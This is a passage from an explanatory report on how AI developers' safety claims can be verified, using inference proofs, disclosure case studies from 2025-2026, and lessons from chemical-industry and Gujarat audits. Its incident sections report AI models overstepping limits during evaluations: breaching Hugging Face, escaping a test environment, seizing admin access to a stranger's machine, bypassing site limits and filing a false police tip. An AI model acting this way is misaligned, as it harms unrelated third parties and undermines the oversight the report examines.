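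| System | Model | Cost of proving | What it proves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time; 17 seconds to check | By default, that one token follows from the committed weights and the preceding text | Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) |
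| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the usual time, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens; 19 seconds to check | A whole reply, including any random choice of words, but without hiding the weights | Solberg (2026), in *Sable* |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time | A run using the model's normal arithmetic | Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next* |

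The multiples for FlashProve and Sable use different baselines, so they don't show which is more efficient. Solberg estimates that proofs of Sable's kind would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses, which makes Sable unsuitable for closed models in its present form. The start-up Attestable has reported 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

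FlashProve and Sable both require the developer to convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, and they prove what that version computed. Models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the steps. Solberg notes that FlashProve's version disagreed with the ordinary model about the likeliest next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If those disagreements were independent, the two versions would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times.

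Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that researchers saw the same problem in practice, when none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. To use such a proof, Norvane would have to test and serve the whole-number version, or accept a check that tolerates some differences. Song is trying to remove this restriction, but so far the full proof covers only a very small model.

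The software could also have faults. Anthropic used Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. But the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security. An error in the checking program could let a false proof through, and an error in the proving program could leak the weights. The time it takes to produce a proof might also reveal something about the weights, according to Infobae.

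### Is the tested model the one answering customers?

An outside evaluator normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one a company serves. Norvane could show that the two models are the same by using one fingerprint for both the test and its replies to customers.

On 1 June, Norvane publishes the fingerprint of the whole-number version of N4, and the auditor publishes the fingerprint of an automated test with 50 questions. N4 is too large for an enclave, so Norvane runs it on the questions on its own machines and produces a proof for each answer. The auditor checks the proofs against N4's fingerprint, grades the answers and publishes a signed score. If N4 were the size of Sable's model and each question and answer came to 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost $3.20. Norvane sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next test.

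Norvane releases N4 on 10 June and promises to prove any answer on request. In July, a customer asks for proof of an answer. The customer's computer checks the proof using the question, the answer and the fingerprint from 1 June. If the check succeeds, the answer came from the weights that passed the test.

Proving a million 4,096-token replies a day would cost $64,000 a day at Sable's price, but random checks would be enough to catch most cheating. If Norvane secretly used another model for 1% of replies, 500 randomly chosen replies would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one substituted reply (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), which Norvane would be unable to prove. The 500 proofs would cost $32. This works only if Norvane cannot predict which replies people will ask about. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that FlashProve generates its proof after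 the user has the answer, so the checks would find substitutions after the fact.

When Norvane adds web browsing to N4 in August, the weights do not change, so their fingerprint stays the same and every proof still succeeds, even though the earlier tests no longer describe the product. To prevent this, Norvane must also commit to the filters, tools and hidden instructions around the model. An enclave could cover these, unlike a proof about the weights alone, because the chip identifies the software it runs.

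### What lies outside the proof

A valid proof doesn't show that the test was a good one. If N4 recognises the test and behaves better than it does with customers, its fingerprint won't reveal the difference, because its weights are the same in both situations.

These methods also reveal little about how staff behaved. If Norvane's policy requires the chief scientist to approve each release, a dated fingerprint can show that an approval form existed on 9 June, but not that the chief scientist had read the test results or that nobody had pressured them to sign.

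Even if every proof about N4 succeeds, Norvane's staff could be using a far more capable N5 internally. Ruling that out requires accounting for the company's computing hardware, so the two highest assurance levels depend on tools that Brundage and colleagues considered not yet feasible.

Proofs about training might eventually help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested its method on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token sample took 130.6 seconds, and a frontier training run involves trillions of tokens.

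Of the voluntary principles, these techniques best fit action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, on reporting test results for each significant release. Developers could prove both the score and the version tested for automated tests of a model's abilities, limitations and refusals. Human red-teaming is harder to cover, although testers can publish the fingerprint of the model they attacked. Commitments would also strengthen the records that action 1 and the OECD's accountability principle call for, because a company could not rewrite a file without changing its fingerprint.

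The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If Norvane defined its threshold as a score on an agreed automated test, an enclave could certify whether N4 had breached it without releasing any dangerous answers. When Norvane withholds results from the public, it could publish a fingerprint of the results file and give the full file to its home government. The public would then know that the file existed, and the government could confirm that Norvane had not altered it after publishing the fingerprint.

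Most of the other promises concern people and institutions. No proof about a model can establish that Norvane shared an incident promptly, gave its safety team enough resources or involved outsiders in its decisions.

All the language models in these prototypes have weights that anyone can download. None of the prototypes confirmed a frontier developer's published safety claim about a closed model, and Ticong found no announced plan to use FlashProve in Anthropic's commercial Claude services. Developers could publish a fingerprint in each system card without new research, and outside testers could then compare it with the model they received.

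## Cases where disclosures were late, missing or contradicted

If a developer publishes no safety information on the day it releases a model, outsiders have no safety claims to test. Google and xAI both did this in 2025, although both had signed the Seoul commitments. In 2026, the more serious gaps in disclosure involved incidents that companies discovered late or that victims announced first.

### Google's late model card

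Google had promised three times to report on its models. In the 2023 White House pledges, it agreed to publish safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing for major new models. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company also committed to follow the Hiroshima Code and made similar promises in Seoul.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Journalists needed only the release date and the text of Google's promises to notice the omission. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no card because the release was "experimental". But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to all its free users, who number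 in the hundreds of millions.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A 17-page update on 28 April described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

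In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that its development process included rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. When TIME asked, Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release, although most readers would take its earlier reply to mean that the institute had tested the model beforehand. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

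Whether Google broke a promise depends on which commitment is applied. Transformer argued that the model was clearly within the scope of the White House pledge because Google had called it state of the art. The critics' case is weaker under the Seoul text, which sets no date for reporting on a model. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the parliamentarians' letter, accuses Google in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* of violating the spirit of clause I, on assessing risks before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating clause VIII, on explaining what role outsiders play. Google says it assessed the risks before deployment, but nobody outside the company has confirmed or refuted this. The complaint about clause VIII is stronger because the phrase "third-party external testers" only partly explained that role, and for four months readers could not tell from it whether any government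 had been involved.

The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a timetable for its reports, and to name its testers with dates. According to TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google's replies supplied names but no timetable.

OpenAI also published the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late, in February 2025. It decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That may be consistent with the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models.

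### xAI's missing reports

xAI had not signed the White House pledges, so its main promise was the one it made in Seoul, to be transparent about its models' abilities and risks. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a report existed or was coming, and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but Hendrycks's statement gave readers no way to answer either question.

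xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. Yet on 29 August TIME reported that xAI still had not published any safety report on Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than the date on it, which records only when the company last updated the file. For a dispute about lateness, an archived copy of the web page would be better evidence than a date the company typed.

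The criticism seems to have had some effect. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), on its next model, is dated 19 September and describes safety tests before release and filters on user inputs. But in July 2026 the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety benchmarks, according to Forkast. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists, so unless Forkast overlooked it, the company again published the card after the model. Publicity in 2025 probably led xAI to report on two models without making such reporting routine.

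### A breach that the victim announced first

Under action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, developers should work towards sharing information about incidents. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, announced that an AI-driven attack had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation.

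According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the models' unusual activity, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and that the two teams had then made contact. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. But Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have announced it if Hugging Face had not. Some evidence suggests that it would have. The day before, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted, OpenAI had described another incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

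Hugging Face, the victim, also gave a detailed account sooner than OpenAI. On 29 July, it published a 23-page report while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's fuller account followed on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and with reduced safeguards. System cards accompany releases, so OpenAI's published cards contained nothing about this model.

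OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and gave METR and Redwood Research the limited access described earlier.

### Anthropic's prompt disclosure and its correction

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents, which is how action 4 ought to work. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. It notified those organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, apparently before anyone outside the company had connected the attacks to Claude.

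Anthropic searched for its own failures, warned the victims and told the public within a week. It also stated how many runs it searched, which companies rarely do. However, the earliest attack dated from April, so Anthropic had overlooked it for about three months.

Anthropic handled the timing of its disclosure better than the explanation. It called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, the test machines had internet access although the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. Forkast objected that Anthropic's explanation was too simple, given the data it had released on the models' behaviour. Outsiders could make this argument only because Anthropic had published that data along with its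 conclusion.

In September Anthropic revised its count of break-ins and its explanation. It had found a fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. This one happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally disabled its intended target and tried eight times to abandon the task. When it could not, it found a stranger's machine, took administrator control using a password stored there, and viewed one person's private information. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated party.

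Anthropic now partly blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models. The faulty set-up still explains how the models got online, so the July account was incomplete rather than false. The omission matters to anyone deciding whether the models are safe, because correcting the set-up would not make them less reckless.

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, and METR reviewed it in March. Neither the report nor the review could account for the January break-in, because Anthropic didn't find it until August.

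The correction came with practical changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's next disclosure was about much less dangerous behaviour but took longer. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, writing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according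 to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. It planned to publish its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, two days later. The police announced the tip first, in the interests of "full government transparency", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

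The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. Anthropic then took nine days, so a promise to notify victims within, say, ten days of discovering an incident would not have led to an earlier call. The July search could not have caught the tip because it covered cybersecurity evaluations, and the tip came from an ordinary web task.

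Anthropic replied that the transcript suggested Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, and that this incident and the others in the report had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) provides independent evidence about the tip: police found it in their own records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators. For most of the other incidents, readers have only Anthropic's assessment. In one, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and in another, Mythos 5 reached public data that normally costs money. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed at their request, to protect their systems. The request is reasonable, but it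 means journalists cannot ask those organisations how much harm the model did.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

### The resignation of OpenAI's report writer

OpenAI sets out its promises about when a model is safe to release in its Preparedness Framework, and its system cards are the main public evidence of whether it keeps them. David Robinson helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He was therefore probably better placed than almost anyone to compare the published framework with what happened inside the company.

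Robinson resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. He objected mainly to releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of protection and slower planning.

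OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. There is good evidence for the second claim, because OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after the model did badly in alignment tests. But it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so the cancellation does little to answer the complaint about pace. OpenAI also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, though it did not present either as a response to the resignation.

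Robinson's case is weaker evidence about disclosure than his job might suggest. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as being about culture rather than a missing rule, and none of the news accounts mentions any system card statement that he called false. This is limited reassurance, because as a former employee he may still have duties of confidentiality. His essay bears on whether OpenAI's practices are good enough, but leaves open whether its reports describe them accurately.

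Staff who stay face a harder choice. Within days of the cancelled release, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It is not publicly known whether any had raised a safety concern, and a company that guards dangerous technology needs such policies. But an employee who finds that a system card contradicts the test logs would struggle to prove it without the logs, and showing them to a journalist would probably violate similar policies.

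### How the gaps came to light

| Case | Who made it public | What they needed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists | The release date and Google's promises | 22 days from release to a card, 34 to detailed results |
| Grok 4 | Journalists | The release date and xAI's promise | 42 days from release to a card, by the card's own date |
| Hugging Face breach | The victim, then OpenAI | Security records | OpenAI named its models five days after the victim's announcement |
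| Claude's break-ins | Anthropic | Transcripts of its tests | Over three months from the earliest break-in found in July; about eight from the one found later |
| False police tip | The police, after Anthropic told them | Transcripts of its tests | About 12 weeks from the tip |
| OpenAI's safety culture | A former employee | Experience inside the company | Three and a half years after joining |

Journalists are good at catching late or missing reports. They also got Google to disclose information it had not volunteered, including when the UK institute received Gemini. But they found no false test results in these cases, and probably could not have, because the proof would be in the company's records. Victims can notice an attack without the developer's help, although the police in Philadelphia did not recognise the tip as Claude's work until Anthropic told them. No regulator uncovered any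 of the six cases. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach came only after OpenAI had admitted its part.

The companies' own searches, usually prompted from outside, produced the most detailed revelations. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and METR's request for transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports how far Anthropic had widened its review by September. Evidence of most of these failures had been in the companies' files for months, so the number publicly known depends heavily on how hard each company has searched.

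### Why the cases do not give a rate

The six cases show that signatories can release leading models without a safety report, that a developer can miss an attack by its own model for months, and that a company's first explanation of an incident can omit an important cause. They do not show how often any of this happens, because nobody has compiled a complete list of releases and incidents from which to draw a fair sample.

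Even Anthropic's unusually good figures aren't enough to calculate how often a model attacks when it can. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a model could break into a stranger's computer only if its test machine was connected to the internet by mistake. A perfectly isolated model would have a clean record whatever it was inclined to do. The useful figure is the share of mistakenly connected runs in which the model attacked, which could be far higher.

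Attention is uneven too. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group was concerned about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). A late report from a less famous company, or one that publishes mainly in Chinese, would probably attract fewer reporters and no letter from Parliament. Missing documents are also much easier to spot than false ones, so the absence of a proven lie about test results in these cases is only weak evidence that developers don't lie about them. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public.

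A company that searches for its incidents and publishes them can look more dangerous than one that does neither. Suppose that Norvane, the invented developer, has ten incidents in a year, finds eight by searching its transcripts and publishes them all. A competitor has 40 incidents and never searches for them. If outsiders discover one in 20 of the competitor's incidents, the public learns of two. Norvane then appears four times as dangerous as its competitor, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

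The competitor also has a commercial reason not to start searching. Customers could weaken that reason by asking every developer how many transcripts it had examined, over what period, and how many planted test incidents its search had caught. If Norvane's search caught 80 of 100 planted incidents that resembled real ones, its eight published incidents would imply about ten in all, while the competitor could give no estimate because it had not searched.

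## What voluntary reporting and auditing achieved in other industries

Companies have been making voluntary promises about AI safety for only about three years, so it is too early to tell whether the promises change what they do. The American chemical industry adopted a voluntary code in 1989, and researchers who compared pollution from plants inside and outside the scheme found that the code didn't make its members cut pollution faster than other companies. Economists who ran an experiment in India found that auditors often reported false figures until someone other than their clients chose and paid them.

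### A code without penalties

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

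The American chemical industry's trade association created its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

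The Hiroshima framework also relies on self-reporting that nobody has to check. The White House pledges had even less oversight. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the association. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far above or below that level each of 3,606 plants was between 1987 and 1996.

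Members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and to pollute more for their size and type of business. After the code began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. In another comparison, members appeared to improve more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore provides weak evidence that the code slowed members' progress and no evidence that it sped it up.

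Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, nevertheless fell by nearly half over the decade. The association could have truthfully announced that its members were polluting much less than before the code, and many readers would have credited the code. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Similarly, if AI models become harder to misuse over the next five years, every company that signed the Seoul commitments will be able to point to the improvement, even if companies that never signed improved just as much.

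### Did joining make companies worse?

The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. The code would look worse than it was if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, and better than it was if companies that already planned to clean up joined for the publicity.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the data King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plants' output. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of that year's output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

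To account for companies choosing whether to join, they looked at each company's other plants. Suppose that local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no new reason of its own to pollute less. If Dow joins for this reason and the Louisiana plant's emissions change, membership is probably the cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

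The final version of the study, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier version found no reduction on average, and increases of 7–9% in only some tests. The size of the increase is therefore much less certain than the lack of improvement.

King and Lenox suggest that a code could make things worse by making its members look alike, so that campaigners and customers find it harder to identify the worst companies. A poor performer can join, point to its membership when something goes wrong, and make less effort to improve. The emblem that the OECD gives to organisations that complete the Hiroshima questionnaire could have the same effect, because careful and careless developers can both display it.

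The code may have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's research on accidents, published in 2013, was more favourable to self-regulation than their work on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The difference may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI developers will probably follow voluntary principles more closely on failures that lose them customers than on dangers that mainly threaten the public.

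Researchers could not easily repeat these studies on AI. Most of the leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments, so there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions reports, which used the same units for every plant and existed before the code did. But the plants reported their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

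### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that a code like Responsible Care might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The association later moved in that direction by requiring outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal government report as evidence that the research had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

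*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system, which began in 2005. All members had to pass audits by the end of 2007, with accredited firms visiting both headquarters and plants, and had to renew their certificates every three years. This was much more demanding than the old self-assessment, and more demanding than anything in the Hiroshima framework.

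Certification doesn't seem to have reduced pollution. The published version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, however, so certification could have prevented some without the study detecting it.

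The result on pollution was most likely disappointing because auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. The company chose the goals, and auditors did not have to confirm that its emissions were below a particular level. Certification also came late. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so a voluntary scheme had less to add.

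Evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certification. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones, although another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Companies usually choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care required every member to get certified. Certification may help managers who already want to improve but do little for those who only want to keep their membership.

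The same difficulty affects comparisons between sustainability reports with and without external assurance. Where assurance is voluntary, companies with good records have more reason to buy it. An assured report may therefore be more accurate because the accountant corrected it, or because the company was already more careful. Comparing the draft with the published report would help to separate these explanations. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR provided some evidence of this kind by describing errors that Anthropic had corrected before publication.

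AI developers can already have their management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Norvane, the invented developer, could earn a certificate by assigning responsibilities, setting targets and reviewing them regularly, and then release its model N4 with safeguards that fail one time in five. The certificate would be accurate, and a customer could learn something from it about how Norvane is run. But to determine whether N4 is safe, an auditor would need to test the safeguards and compare the result with a stated limit.

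### Where self-regulation had more force

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A regulator backed the institute, which twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case, the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

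Frontier AI, like nuclear power, involves a small number of companies, and a disaster at one would damage them all. But regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a cautious company had less to fear from a reckless rival. AI developers compete fiercely, so their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would find it much harder to report a member to the authorities, especially since the other members would profit from the report.

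Campaigners can also put pressure on companies. Kogen's 2024 study of Ranking Digital Rights, the index of technology and telecommunications companies mentioned earlier, found that campaigners used its scores on privacy and freedom of expression to do this. The study relied on interviews, which could show that companies came under pressure but not that anyone's privacy improved, and the scores for AI companies have the same limit.

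### Auditors chosen by their clients

Compulsory audits can fail too. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and $27 million for other work that year. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after announcing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. Both companies paid their own auditors, who risked losing the work if they asked too many awkward questions.

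Two scandals can't show how often this happens, since auditors also miss fraud because clients deceive them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites more systematic evidence from credit ratings. Researchers compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

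After Enron, the United States set up a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

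### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

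The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
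3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for both groups were as follows.

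| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have preferred figures just within the limit because these attracted less attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

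Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reduction was almost all in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference was due to a few extremely high readings in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

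The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It warned a plant of closure or ordered its utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

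The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What AI auditing could copy

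A central fund would be easy to afford. Four basic audits a year for each of the twelve developers with a safety framework would cost a total of $28.8 million, at the high end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US audit regulator created after the Enron scandal.

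Random assignment would be harder for AI because few organisations can do the work. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, while METR carried out all six of the AI reviews described earlier. Complex clients also take time to understand, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that their auditors might stay with the same company for longer than a year. A three-year assignment would let an auditor learn how Norvane works without having to please Norvane to keep the job.

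Reviewers depend on AI companies for access as well as money. A reviewer who takes no fee from Norvane may still soften a report to get access to its next model. A central fund would not remove this incentive unless Norvane also agreed in advance to admit whichever auditor the fund sent.

The most useful practice to copy would be repeating a sample of the auditor's work, but this requires an agreed way to measure the result. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Some AI claims are at least as easy to check. If Norvane reports that N4 refused 97% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, a second team can run the same requests on the same saved version of the model, which, unlike a chimney's emissions, does not change from day to day.

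Many of AI developers' most important safety claims cannot be checked by measurement. For example, Anthropic's statement that its models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment rests on judgement. If auditors of such claims earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to guess that team's answer. The two teams could also agree because both had made the same mistake.

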